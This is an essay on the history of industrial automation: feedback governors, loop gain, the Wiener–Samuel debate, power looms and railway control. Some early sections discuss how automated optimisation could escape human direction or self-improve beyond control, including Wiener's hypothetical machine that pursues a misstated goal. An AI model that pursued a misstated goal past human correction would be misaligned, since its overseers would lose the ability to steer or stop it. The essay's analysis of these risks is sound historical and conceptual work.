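# Automation in the history of industry, and when automated optimisation could run away from human direction

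## What automation is and what it would mean for it to run away

Automation means handing a task, including the decisions within it, to a machine that does it without step-by-step human action. Industry has automated in waves since the power looms of the early nineteenth century, and each wave changed what firms did and who directed the work. Most public debate has been about jobs. A less common worry, dating back to at least 1863, is that machines might improve, or simply operate, in ways that people can no longer steer. Judging whether that could happen relies largely on ideas that engineers developed for steam engines, well before computers existed.

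### Mechanisation, automation, automated optimisation

Many writers treat mechanisation and automation as the same thing. Janssen, Donker and colleagues (2019), in *History and future of human-automation interaction*, adopt the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*'s distinction: mechanisation is the simple replacement of human labour by machines, while automation generally means joining machines into a system that governs itself. A plain water-driven flour mill is mechanisation in this sense. The river turns the stones, and the miller still judges how fast to feed the grain and how fine to grind it. (Usage varies. A history of automation in the LSE's business review counts the same mills as early automation.)

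In eighteenth- and early nineteenth-century France, Basile Bouchon, and after him Vaucanson and Jacquard, built looms in which perforated paper or cards selected the threads to lift for each row of cloth. As the Computer History Museum's *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs* points out, early machines did not replace only brawn, because these looms also took over the intricate skills of master weavers. The decisions within the task had passed to the machine, although a person had made every one of them in advance when punching the pattern.

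Automated optimisation is a machine process that searches for, and acts on, whatever scores best on a stated goal. People specify how results are scored, but not the steps the machine takes. Henry Ford's engineers did this kind of search by hand in 1913 and 1914, and the LSE history quotes their times for assembling one car chassis. Static assembly took just under twelve and a half man-hours. The first crude line, in August 1913, took five and five-sixths man-hours, and by October a longer line took slightly less than three. Assembly took longer in a trial with 191 men pushing the work along 300 feet by hand, so the engineers installed an endless chain, then spent four months adjusting the height and speed of the lines. By the end of April 1914 they had cut the time to ninety-three man-minutes. In automated optimisation, the machine does this trying, scoring and revising. For example, an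 oil-refinery computer can keep adjusting temperatures and flows toward whichever settings earn the most. People no longer choose those settings, only how earnings are measured.

### The governor

In a feedback loop, a process's output returns as its input. Negative feedback damps a change and positive feedback enlarges it. The standard industrial example of negative feedback is the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. Two weighted arms spin with the engine's shaft. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and narrow the steam valve, so less steam enters and the engine slows. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens again. The Clerk Maxwell Foundation likens the governor to cruise control in a car. If the linkage were connected backwards, so that the outward swing opened the valve, the same parts would produce positive feedback. A faster engine would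 receive more steam and speed up further, until something broke or the boiler ran short of steam.

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell gave the subject its mathematics. In a paper of 1868, Maxwell, in *On Governors*, asked what happens after something disturbs a governed machine, such as a sudden change in its load. The disturbance may do one of four things:

1. It may grow continually.
2. It may shrink continually.
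3. It may become an oscillation whose swings keep growing.
4. It may become an oscillation whose swings keep shrinking.

In a good governor, any disturbance must shrink, either steadily or in swings. Maxwell also distinguished governors proper from what he called moderators. A moderator adds resistance in proportion to the excess speed, so if the driving power rises, the engine settles at a slightly higher speed. Watt's own device was a moderator by this definition. In a governor proper, the correction keeps growing for as long as the speed is too high, which brings the engine back to exactly its normal speed.

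The more thorough correction carries a risk of its own. Maxwell's colleague Fleeming Jenkin had built a governor with an adjustable strength. As he made the regulation more and more rapid, the governor at last began to dance and the main shaft to jerk. Maxwell worked out when this happens. For Jenkin's design, the disturbance dies out only if

(F/M + Y/B) × Y/B > G/B

where M and B are the moments of inertia of the machine and of the governor's moving part (how strongly each resists a change in its rotation), F is the force that each unit of excess speed brings into play, Y is the fluid friction on the governor, and G is the braking that each unit of governor movement applies. Set M, B, F and Y all to 1, purely for illustration, and the condition becomes G < 2. With a braking strength of 1.9 the engine settles. With 2.1 each swing exceeds the one before, until the governor reaches the end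 of its travel. Maxwell's remedy was more friction, from a weight hanging in a viscous liquid: double Y in the example and the ceiling on G rises from 2 to 6. So a corrective device can itself feed the disturbance if it acts too strongly for the damping available, and adding a control to a process does not by itself make the process stable.

### Loop gain

Loop gain is the size of a change after one pass round a feedback loop, divided by its size before. For example, a maker of machine tools may use its own tools to build the next generation. If a 1 per cent improvement in the tools makes possible a further 0.5 per cent improvement in their successors, the gain is 0.5. The next two passes add 0.25 and 0.125 per cent, and the whole series adds up to 2 per cent. For any gain g below 1, the total is the original improvement multiplied by 1/(1 − g), so a gain of 0.9 turns 1 per cent into 10 per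 cent. At a gain of 1.1 the formula no longer applies, because each pass adds more than the last and the total grows without limit.

| Loop gain | Change on the tenth pass | Total after ten passes | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 6.86 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 2.59 | 18.53 | no limit |

After ten passes, the totals for gains of 0.9 and 1.1 are close enough that an observer with rough data could easily confuse them, even though the first process is most of the way to its ceiling and the second has no ceiling. A technology can also improve itself a great deal without running away. At a gain of 0.99, the original change grows a hundredfold and then stops. To show that a process will run away, one therefore has to estimate the gain as well as show that a loop exists.

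The same arithmetic also describes Maxwell's oscillations. If each pass reverses the direction of the change, a gain of 0.5 gives 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which settles at two-thirds of the original disturbance, while a gain of 1.1 makes the swings grow wider each time.

In any real process, the gain rarely stays fixed. Materials, money or ideas run short as the process expands, so a gain that starts above 1 may fall below it. Each pass also takes time. At a gain of 1.1, a change doubles in a little over seven passes, which takes nearly fifteen years if each pass is a two-year product generation, or about seven milliseconds if each pass takes one millisecond.

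### Two different ways to lose hold

Runaway acceleration is growth that speeds up without added outside input. Loss of human direction means that people can no longer set or correct the goal of a process, or stop the process from working towards it. Either can occur without the other, though popular accounts tend to treat them as the same thing.

Runaway acceleration and loss of human direction can occur separately. In a plant where robots build more robots from materials already on the site, with a loop gain above 1, output grows faster and faster without anyone adding anything. If the owner can still choose next month's model and cut the power this afternoon, the plant has runaway acceleration but is still under human direction. An automatic pumping station, by contrast, might keep a low-lying district dry at the same steady rate for thirty years. If by then its programmers have retired,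 nobody dares alter the code, and switching it off would flood ten thousand homes, people have lost direction of it without any acceleration.

Another danger, easily mistaken for the loss of human direction, is that only a few people keep control. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) quotes a 1950 warning of this kind by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who feared that a small group might use machines, "helpless by themselves", to increase its control over everybody else.

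Acceleration can end human direction by making a process too fast for people to correct. A process that makes a decision every millisecond makes 300,000 decisions in the five minutes that a person might take to notice a fault, understand it and act. If every decision is wrong by one cent and the errors add up, the delay costs $3,000, which a firm can survive. If instead each decision multiplies the accumulated error by just 1.001, the error doubles about every 0.7 seconds, or more than 430 times in the five minutes. No physical quantity can double that often. The process would hit some limit, perhaps an empty account or a broken machine, long before the person reached the switch, so their formal power to stop it would be of no practical use.

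### From Butler's letter to Wiener's premises

The fear of runaway machines dates from the Victorian era. On 13 June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the young Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". In it, Butler applied the new theory of evolution to engineering. He compared the lever, which he treated as the primordial form of mechanical life, with the machinery of the steamship *Great Eastern*, and concluded that machines had advanced far faster than animals and plants. He then asked what sort of creature would succeed man as master of the earth. The letter closes with a call to destroy every machine, which Integral World reasonably suggests may have been partly a joke. Butler later worked the idea into his novel *Erewhon* (1872). His argument is thin because it compares two rates of progress and extends them without explaining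 how people, who were making all the improvements, would lose control.

Wiener tried to supply that account. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and named it after the Greek word for steersman, which is also the root of "governor". He pointed out that Butler's machines had only power, whereas those of his own day had a certain degree of thinking and communication. Wiener made his case in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), a *Science* article based on a lecture he had given the previous December. His argument has four premises and a conclusion.

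1. Machines can produce results that their designers did not foresee. Wiener's evidence was a program for playing checkers (draughts) that reviewed its past games, changed the weight it gave to each feature of a position so as to fit the games it had won, and could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play.
2. Within their range machines act far faster than people, and people may need longer to understand what a machine is doing than the machine needs to finish doing it.
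3. People can correct a machine only if the relevant information reaches them in time. Wiener compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand, because no signal tells him where his limbs are.
4. A machine pursues its goal as stated, and people seldom state everything they want. If commanders trained a machine on a war game whose scoring rules left something out, it might win on points and lose the country.
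5. Therefore, where a machine's action is too fast or too irrevocable to interrupt, people are safe only if they were right at the outset that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Wiener's industrial example was an imaginary bottle factory. The owner programs it for maximum productivity, and goes bankrupt making bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He is ruined because news from the market reaches him slowly, not because the factory is especially fast. This fits Wiener's view that trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge later added that automation changes how people behave around it, so the human controller may be less ready to act than the designer assumed.

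None of the five steps requires acceleration. Wiener's argument concerns only the loss of human direction. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, credits I. J. Good with the separate idea that AI might improve itself rapidly until people lost control. Wiener also drew an analogy with slavery, arguing that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and that clever Greek slaves must often have managed their Roman owners. This is the weakest part of the article, because a Greek slave had wishes of his own and the bottle factory does not need any to cause damage.

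### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Any intentions it seems to show, he argued, are the programmer's or are derived from them by rules the programmer set.

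Samuel was thus denying Wiener's first premise, that machines can go beyond what their designers gave them. Wiener had opened his article by rejecting the view that Samuel defended. The two men agreed about speed. In the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) reports that Samuel kept losing to his own program. Samuel explained that it used nothing unknown to people, but that its memory, accuracy and speed let it finish in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years.

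The case against Samuel holds even if he was right about originality. The bottle factory is dangerous because it does only what its owner put into it. The premises about timely information and badly stated goals don't require the machine to be original, and the conclusion follows from them and the premise about speed. A machine that can surprise its owner adds to the danger, because the owner has more outcomes to foresee.

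Samuel's second claim bears on acceleration. He told *Fortune* that people would one day write programs that modify their own rules, and even programs that direct one machine to design and build a more powerful one. He added that no machine could do this until people had shown it how, which would require still greater understanding from them. If he was right, every pass through the loop depends on human understanding as an outside input, so the loop cannot speed up on its own and runaway acceleration in computing is impossible.

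There was evidence against it even then. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, a machine whose connections strengthened automatically after successful responses, was learning to recognise letters without anyone writing rules for what makes a letter. Samuel conceded that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently of people, but thought building one was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. Burck supported him by estimating that copying the brain's parts would cost over $1 quintillion, but the article's own figures (10 billion cells at 5 cents each, with an average of 100 connections per cell at a cent each) come to roughly $10 billion. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, AI pioneers at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, disagreed with Samuel and expected programs that would rewrite themselves from experience.

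Two other critics in the same article, David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, revived Wiener's point about speed. They warned that military computers might react so quickly that the people nominally making the judgments would have no time to make them. Burck answered that competition protected business, at least, because a company that handed its decisions to a machine would lose to smarter rivals. That assumes rivals who keep people in charge will do better, which is an empirical question whose answer may change as machines improve.

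In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, written after Wiener's death, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later fears an almost paranoid obsession and "largely unjustified". He also remarked in the same note that the automatic factory Wiener had imagined was still not fully realised. This weakens his dismissal, because twenty years without trouble are little evidence about the danger of a machine that nobody had yet fully built.

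### Four questions

The dispute and the arithmetic of loops yield four questions that apply to a cotton mill as well as to a research laboratory.

1. Who sets the goal, and who can change it? A complete answer names the people, since direction by a few and direction by nobody are different problems.
2. How fast do errors grow compared with human correction? The time for correction includes the time that news of the error takes to reach someone able to act.
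3. Does the output improve the process itself, and how strongly? This is the question about loop gain, and a bare "yes" does not settle it.
4. Who can stop the process, and at what cost? A switch that nobody can afford to use gives little control.

In Wiener's bottle factory, the owner sets the goal and can change it whenever he likes. Errors accumulate at a steady daily rate, but he learns of them six months late. The bottles do nothing to improve the factory, so there is no self-reinforcing loop that could run away. He can stop the line at any time, and idle machinery would cost him far less than bankruptcy, but he has to find out in time that he should stop it.

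## Power looms and the cotton mill

Cotton weaving was one of the first trades in which a powered machine did the central task and a person tended it. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2016) that a good British hand-loom weaver around 1800 sent the shuttle across the loom about 100 times a minute. For each crossing, or pick, he raised some of the lengthwise threads (the warp) and lowered others, threw the shuttle through the gap between them to lay a crosswise thread (the weft), and beat that thread against the finished cloth with a comb called the reed. As he worked, he let out more warp from a beam at one end of the loom and wound cloth onto a beam at the other. He spent about a third of his working time setting up the loom and mending broken threads.

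The first power looms made all of these movements, but people still had to deal with interruptions. In *More Machines or Better Machines?*, the economist James Bessen (2008) used old weaving manuals and working museum looms to work out how often these occurred. At 130 picks a minute, a loom emptied its bobbin of weft about every seven minutes. A weft thread broke about every 28 minutes and a warp thread about every 46. Each time, the loom stood still until a weaver changed the shuttle or tied the thread. A loom that could weave four yards an hour wove only three if it stood idle for a quarter of the time, and a beginner might keep it running for only a fifth of the time.

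Some faults did damage if the loom kept running. If the shuttle stuck halfway, the reed struck it and could break hundreds of threads, which took about 50 minutes to repair. A device called the protector, fitted to British looms from 1796, checked after every pick that the shuttle had arrived and stopped the loom if it had not. The weft fork stopped the loom when the weft broke or ran out. Without it, the loom kept running, and the weaver might have to wind it back by hundreds of picks. Most American mills did not adopt the weft fork until the 1870s. Like Watt's governor, both devices used negative feedback, though they stopped the machine instead of adjusting its speed. Weavers could look after more looms because they no longer had to watch each one constantly.

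| American weaving of coarse cotton cloth | Looms per weaver | Yards per loom-hour | Yards per weaver-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand loom, 1810 (estimate) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Boston Manufacturing Company, 1819 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Lawrence Company, Lowell, 1835 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 7.2 |
| Lawrence Company, Lowell, 1855 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 13.0 |
| Boott Mills, Lowell, 1876 | 5.7 | 4.1 | 23.1 |
| Three mills, 1901 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 37.2 |

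In the two Lawrence rows, output per weaver nearly doubled in twenty years, although the mill kept essentially the same looms and each loom wove no faster. The increase came from how the owners ran the mill.

### From cottage to mill

Before the power loom, most British cotton weavers worked at home under the putting-out system. A merchant-manufacturer supplied yarn, with the warp already wound on its beam, then collected the cloth and paid by the piece. He chose what to make and set the rate, but the weaver decided when to work. Allen's estimates assume nine and a half hours of actual work a day, five days a week, because weavers commonly took Monday off as well as Sunday.

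Power weaving needed far more capital than hand weaving. A hand loom cost £7 to £10. Allen, using John Lyons's reconstruction of Lancashire mill accounts, describes the smallest efficient power mill as 100 looms driven by a ten-horsepower steam engine, with the building and machinery costing about £4,500. Each weaver tended two looms, so the mill needed 50 weavers, as well as overseers, people to prepare the yarn, and a staff of twelve that included a bookkeeper, an engineer, three mechanics and a watchman. The owner now controlled the machinery, the building and the working hours, and he ran the looms for 12 to 14 hours a day.

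He needed those hours because the early machine was slower than a person. William Horrocks's loom, patented in 1803 and the first to be profitable, averaged 35 picks a minute after stoppages, against 65 for a good hand weaver. It could compete because it ran for longer, because mill owners hired women at lower pay, and because a new machine for stiffening the warp with flour paste freed each weaver to mind a second loom. Allen suggests that the first two advantages fit the economist Stephen Marglin's thesis that factories succeeded partly because owners could dictate the pace and length of the working day. Evidence from later American industry also points to organisation as much as machinery. In *De-skilling*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2023) studied an 1899 government survey of hand and machine work across manufacturing and found that powered machinery explained only 7 to 15 per cent of the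 loss of craft skill.

American owners combined spinning, warp preparation and weaving in one integrated mill, first at Waltham and then at Lowell, Massachusetts. Bessen's study of the Lawrence Company's payroll records shows how much the owners could change on their own authority. During a depression in early 1842, the Lowell mills tried different loom speeds and different numbers of looms per weaver, and from June the Lawrence Company permanently gave each weaver three looms instead of two. The weavers, nearly all of them young New England women, could not keep up, so the mills slowed the looms by about 15 per cent and took roughly a year and a half to return them to the old speed. Meanwhile the owners had cut the piece rate by 28 per cent. On these figures, a weaver with three slowed looms earned about 8 per cent less than before. Once the looms were back to full speed, she earned about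 8 per cent more than before for making 50 per cent more cloth.

Some historians of Lowell have called this "stretch-out" plain exploitation, in which owners made weavers work harder. Bessen objects that weavers had the most reason to work hard in June and July 1842, before the first rate cut, yet their output did not clearly rise until early 1844. He concludes that they were learning to anticipate stoppages and to move efficiently between looms. By his estimate, inventions accounted for at most 0.3 percentage points of the 2.9 per cent annual growth in output per weaver between 1835 and 1855. His timing argument is persuasive about where the extra cloth came from, but it does not refute the complaint about pay, since the mills now paid over a quarter less for weaving each yard (though cloth prices had fallen too).

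### Cheaper cloth and more weavers

*Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) reports that power looms automated 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth over the nineteenth century, yet the number of factory weaving jobs in the United States grew. That cut implies a fifty-fold rise in output per hour. Bessen's earlier working paper measured a rise of about 25-fold, or a cut of 96 per cent, for the weaving step alone on coarse cloth. He gives no count of jobs and refers only to factory weavers, so his claim does not show that the total number of people weaving, including those at home, increased.

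Employment can grow in this way if buyers respond strongly enough to lower prices. Suppose 100 weavers each make 10 yards a day, 1,000 yards in all, and better looms double that to 20 yards each. If wages are the only cost and competition passes the whole saving on to buyers, the price halves. If buyers then want four times as much cloth, the mills need 200 weavers to make 4,000 yards a day. If buyers want only 1.4 times as much, the mills need 70 weavers to make 1,400 yards.

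Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, puts this in a formula. Let A be output per worker, w the wage, p the price and D(p) the amount people buy at that price. Competition makes p = w/A, and employment is L = D(p)/A. If ε is the price elasticity of demand (the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent), then a 1 per cent rise in A changes employment by

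(ε − 1) per cent.

When ε is above 1, automation adds jobs in the industry, and faster automation adds them faster. When ε is below 1, automation removes jobs.

The elasticity of demand falls as cloth gets cheaper, because people buy for their most valued uses first. When cloth is expensive, each member of a household may own one set of clothes, and a lower price brings in second shirts and later curtains. Eventually the household has about as much cloth as it wants at any price. Bessen estimates the elasticity for American cotton cloth at 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption a hundredfold, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour. Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, counts 350,000 production workers in American cotton and synthetic textiles in 1950 and 16,000 in 2011.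 He attributes 71 per cent of that loss to rising productivity that demand no longer matched, but only about a third of the loss after 1995, when foreign competition in finished clothing caused most of the job losses.

Bessen calls his elasticities very rough, and he fitted the demand curve to the same two centuries of data that it explains. The curve fits well, but nobody could have used it in 1950 to warn mill workers of job losses without knowing how close buyers were to having all the cloth they wanted. The argument also applies only while production requires some human labour because, as Bessen acknowledges, if a machine replaces people completely, greater demand for its product creates no more jobs in making it.

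### The hand-loom weavers

The total number of jobs in an industry doesn't show what happened to the people who lost theirs. In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told Parliament that employers who used machines still needed as many workers as before. Britain's hand-loom weavers had reason to disagree, and Ricardo himself later revised his view.

Hand-loom weavers had prospered from an earlier wave of machines. From the 1780s spinning mills produced cheap yarn, and manufacturers competed for people to weave it. By Allen's account there were close to 250,000 weavers at the peak around 1810–20, and during the Napoleonic Wars they earned two or three times a labourer's wage. High pay made even a crude power loom worth building. Allen calculates that, at those wages, Horrocks's loom had to average about 38 picks a minute to return 15 per cent on the investment, which was close to its actual speed.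 If weavers had earned only as much as building labourers, it would have needed to average about 64, a speed loom makers did not achieve until 1822. The linen trade in Ulster supports his argument. Weavers' wages there were low, and manufacturers kept using hand looms until the Famine of the 1840s reduced the workforce and wages rose.

Historians agree that weavers' earnings then collapsed, but they date the fall differently. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that real wages for hand-loom weavers more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Allen places the collapse in the 1820s, with employment falling soon afterwards. The timing affects how much of the collapse power looms can explain, since by Allen's account only a few firms had installed them before 1820. If wages had already halved by then, power looms can hardly have been the main cause of that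 first fall. An overcrowded trade and the end of the wartime boom are more likely causes. Power looms did ensure that earnings never recovered. By the middle of the century, a building labourer in Lancashire earned three or four times as much as a hand weaver.

Many weavers held on for a long time by accepting lower pay. An older history, *The Industrial Revolution*, quotes an investigator, Hickson, who visited a mill with 620 power looms in one room in 1840 and was surprised to learn that cotton weavers still used almost as many hand looms as ever. According to the same book, the weavers in distress were those who worked at home. In the west of England woollen trade, those who worked hand looms in factories had little to complain of, and owners apparently took them on as power looms came in.

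The Luddites, workers who named themselves after a mythical leader called Ned Ludd, began breaking stocking frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811. Cloth finishers in Yorkshire and weavers in Lancashire joined them in 1812, and attacks recurred until 1816. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital offence in 1812, and the government sent troops. Most Luddites were skilled workers who objected to employers using machines to undercut their pay and customary standards. Violent resistance to the power loom broke out again among Coventry's silk weavers in 1831.

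How far the misery spread beyond weaving is less certain. Allen has elsewhere used the name "Engels' pause" for the early decades of the century, when British output per worker grew but real wages hardly did. Acemoglu and Johnson regard the collapse in weaving as beyond dispute, but note that economic historians still disagree about how wages moved across the whole economy. A single average may be hard to agree on because earnings varied so much by occupation. In Allen's Lancashire figures, which cover 90 years, the real earnings of farm labourers changed little, those of building labourers rose steadily, and those of hand weavers rose steeply and then collapsed. Bessen finds that factory workers' wages also stagnated for decades, until skills and training became standardised. He dates the sharp rise in weavers' pay to the late nineteenth century, which was probably too late for somebody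 who was thirty when the stagnation began.

### Who directed the mill

The owners set the mill's goal, which was profit, and could change how they pursued it within weeks, as they did at Lowell. They also set the speed of the looms, which determined the pace of work from minute to minute. Weavers had little say, and a brief walkout at Lowell over a pay cut in 1834 failed.

Some errors in a power loom happened too fast for a person to correct. At 130 passes of the shuttle a minute, less than half a second separated one pass from the next, so no weaver could see a stuck shuttle and stop the reed in time. Loom makers solved this by building in a correction that worked at the machine's own speed. The damage was also limited, since a stuck shuttle ruined the warp on only one loom. The harm to hand weavers took decades, and official investigators described it while it was happening. It went uncorrected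 because the people who controlled the machines were making money from them, and the weavers had no control over them.

Power looms could not build better looms, so they could speed up their own improvement only indirectly, through wages, profits and engineering. The feedback through wages damped itself. High wages had made the power loom worth inventing, but the loom then helped to keep wages low, which made the next labour-saving device less valuable and kept hand weaving cheap enough to survive. A second feedback loop ran through the workshops that built the machinery, where better machine tools cut the price of an American loom from about $75 in 1836 to under $60 in 1902, despite many added improvements. Neither loop produced runaway growth. By Bessen's figures, output per hour in American cotton textiles grew 2.9 per cent a year from 1820 to 1995, with the faster growth at the beginning.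 If the loop gain had been above 1, the growth rate would have risen over time.

Each owner could stop his own mill, and did so every night. He could afford a longer stop for a while, though machinery worth thousands of pounds would earn nothing in the meantime. But no owner could stop power weaving altogether, because if he closed his mill, his customers would buy from his rivals. Only Parliament could have halted the whole trade, and in 1812 it acted to protect the machines.

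## Railways and the invention of the managed firm

Early railways are probably as clear a case as any before computers of an industrial process that the people in charge could not keep up with. When a power loom went wrong, it usually spoiled one piece of cloth, and an overseer in the same room could see it happen. A railway company ran a single process over a hundred miles or more, faster than any messenger could ride, and a mistake at one station could kill people near the next. In the 1840s, American railway managers often did not know where their trains were.

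### The collision at Chester

The Western Railroad ran from Worcester, Massachusetts, over the Berkshire hills to the New York state line, where it met a line to Albany. The company opened the last Massachusetts section on 4 October 1841. The next day, two passenger trains collided head-on at full speed on the single track at Chester. A conductor named Warren and a child died, and several passengers broke limbs.

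The company had two safeguards, and both failed. Warren's eastbound train was fifty minutes late at Chester, and under the printed rules he should have waited there for the westbound train. He went on, and nobody established why. The chief engineer had also written an order telling Warren, if he was late, to wait at Pittsfield until he was a full hour behind time and to stay an hour behind for the rest of the journey. This was sensible, because a train exactly an hour late is as predictable as one on time, provided the other crews know about it. But the company could send the order only by another train. Lee, the conductor carrying it, met Warren at Pittsfield and failed to hand it over.

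No messenger could have overtaken Warren once he left. Two trains ten miles apart, each travelling towards the other at 20 miles an hour, meet in fifteen minutes. A good rider might cover three miles in that time.

The directors held an inquiry at Springfield and asked three citizens to hear the evidence and report the facts. The state legislature ordered its own inquiry into the line's accidents, and its committee examined four of them. In one, in December 1840, a long train with too few brakes ran down a slippery slope at Springfield and through the wall of an engine house, killing four employees. The committee did not find the directors at fault.

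The company reorganised the line anyway. *The Industrial Revolution and the Crisis of Control* (2008), a blogger's summary of work by the sociologist James Beniger, lists synchronised watches, regular data collection and three regional offices among the changes. The business historian Alfred Chandler, in *The Visible Hand* (1977), describes the result as the first carefully defined internal organisation in an American company. He writes that each division had its own managers for trains, track and engines, who reported to headquarters in Springfield.

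The new reporting lines did little to help the owners. George Bliss, the company's president, complained to shareholders in January 1846 that for some years no more than two of the nine directors had lived within about forty miles of the line. He wrote that directors so far away could know little about how it ran, and he wanted a full-time president who lived beside it. In 1841 the company had nearly 2,000 private shareholders, over 1,600 of them with ten shares or fewer, so no owner could run it as a Lancashire manufacturer ran his mill. Salaried managers had to run it, and the directors didn't always watch them closely. Between 1847 and 1850 the cashier embezzled from the company, although a standing committee of directors was responsible for checking the accounts.

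### From timetable to air brake

Over roughly fifty years, railway companies regained control of their trains by six main methods.

| Method | Information | How quickly it arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Timetable and synchronised watches | Where each train ought to be | Known in advance, but unreliable once a train ran late |
| Telegraph dispatch | Where each train was, and which should wait | Seconds by wire, then minutes to write out and deliver |
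| Divisional reporting on the Erie | Delays, their causes and the person responsible | Hourly by telegraph, with daily and monthly reports |
| Block signal | Whether the next stretch of track was empty | Seconds between signalmen, then as soon as the driver saw the signal |
| Interlocking | Whether a signal agreed with the position of the points | At once, through metal bars |
| Air brake | That the train must stop | A few seconds from engine to last carriage |

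Trains running in opposite directions on a single track had to meet where there was a passing track, usually at a station, as Richard Malley explains in an account of an 1865 collision in Connecticut. The number of meetings grows faster than the number of trains. If five trains set out from each end of a line and all are under way together, each has to pass five others, which makes 25 meetings. With ten from each end, there are 100. A timetable can fix the place of each meeting, but a single late train disrupts several of them.

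The telegraph let a manager change where trains would meet while they were running. Historians usually credit Charles Minot, general superintendent of the New York and Erie Railroad, with the first American train order by telegraph, in 1851. Daniel McCallum succeeded him in 1854 and took charge of nearly 500 miles of track. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Big data in the age of the telegraph*, the historian Caitlin Rosenthal argues that McCallum's difficulty was using information, since reports of accidents and delays already reached him almost as they happened. She notes that one delayed train could hold up many others, and a bad schedule change could send two trains towards each other on the same rails.

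McCallum's solution was to put a superintendent in charge of each division, with most of the general superintendent's powers there. *A proper division of responsibilities*, a collection of quotations from his 1856 report to stockholders, includes two further principles. Managers needed a way to know whether people were carrying out their duties, and they needed prompt reports of any failure so "that evils may be at once corrected". This is negative feedback carried out by people, and it meets Wiener's later condition about timely information.

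For example, one of his rules, reproduced in QuoteWise's *Daniel McCallum*, required the conductor of a slow train to report to the division superintendent as soon as he reached the station where a faster train was due to overtake him. He then had to wait there until the fast train had passed, unless the superintendent gave him special orders. Warren had a similar duty to wait at Chester in 1841, but he had no telegraph to check with before he moved.

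McCallum also had the organisation drawn. *New York and Erie Railroad diagram representing a plan of organization* shows the number and class of employees in each department, based on staff returns from September 1855. According to C82's *Making of the New York and Erie Railroad organizational diagram*, the civil engineer George Holt Henshaw drew it, and researchers rediscovered it only in recent decades. The diagram looks like a tree, with the division managers along the branches, where the trains were.

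The telegraph could spread a dispatcher's mistake as fast as a correction. In December 1891 a dispatcher at Putnam, Connecticut, had to get two expresses past a slow freight train when all three needed the same track towards Boston. Four trains collided that morning and two railway workers died, according to *The Day Four Trains Collided in East Thompson*. In September 1907 a mistake in a dispatcher's orders led to the same kind of accident as the one at Chester, a head-on collision near Canaan, New Hampshire, that killed about 25 people, according to US Deadly Events' *1907 — Sep 15, freight and passenger trains collide in dense fog*.

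Block signalling reduced the dependence on schedules. A company divided its line into sections and admitted only one train at a time to each, which kept trains apart even when they ran late. Early versions relied on signalmen sending each other messages, and a message could be true but misleading. On 25 August 1861, on the London and Brighton line, a signalman at one end of the Clayton tunnel asked whether it was clear. His colleague at the other end had just seen a train come out and replied that it was. A second train was still inside, backing towards the entrance, and a third ran into it, killing twenty-three people.

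Interlocking removed some of these chances for error. Metal bars connect the levers in a signal box, so a signalman cannot signal a train to proceed while the points (the movable rails that switch a train from one track to another) are set for the wrong route. Like the protector on a power loom, the device works at the speed of the machine and does not rely on anybody paying attention.

The air brake shortened the delay before a train began to slow. On older trains, the driver whistled and brakemen turned a handwheel on each carriage. If they took ten seconds to respond, a train moving at 40 miles an hour travelled almost 600 feet before it began to slow. In George Westinghouse's automatic brake of 1872, a pipe of compressed air runs the length of the train and every carriage has its own air tank. The brakes stay off while the pressure in the pipe holds. The driver applies them by letting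 air out. If the train breaks in two, the pressure also falls and both halves stop. Stock exchanges now use circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically, for a similar purpose.

British railway companies were slow to accept the automatic brake. In the 1870s the Board of Trade, the government department that inspected railways, wanted one brake for the whole country, and most scientists and officials favoured Westinghouse's. Most railwaymen preferred the Smith vacuum brake, although it was neither automatic nor instantaneous. In 1889 an excursion train with a non-automatic vacuum brake stalled on a hill near Armagh, in Ireland. The crew uncoupled the rear carriages, which lost their main brake, rolled back down the hill and hit the next train. Eighty people died. Parliament made block signalling, interlocking and automatic brakes compulsory for passenger trains that year, and the United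 States Congress required air brakes in 1893.

### Chandler and Beniger

Chandler built a general theory on this history. Expensive equipment pays only if traffic moves through it quickly and steadily. At high speed and volume, each movement depends on many others, so someone has to schedule them in advance and correct them at short notice. Markets are too slow to do this. If two trains were fifteen minutes from colliding, no auction could decide in time which should wait. Companies therefore hired salaried managers, arranged them in levels, and gave them coordinating work that markets had done. Chandler called this the "visible hand" of management, in contrast to Adam Smith's invisible hand. Once such a company could coordinate more cheaply than separate traders, it grew by taking their business.

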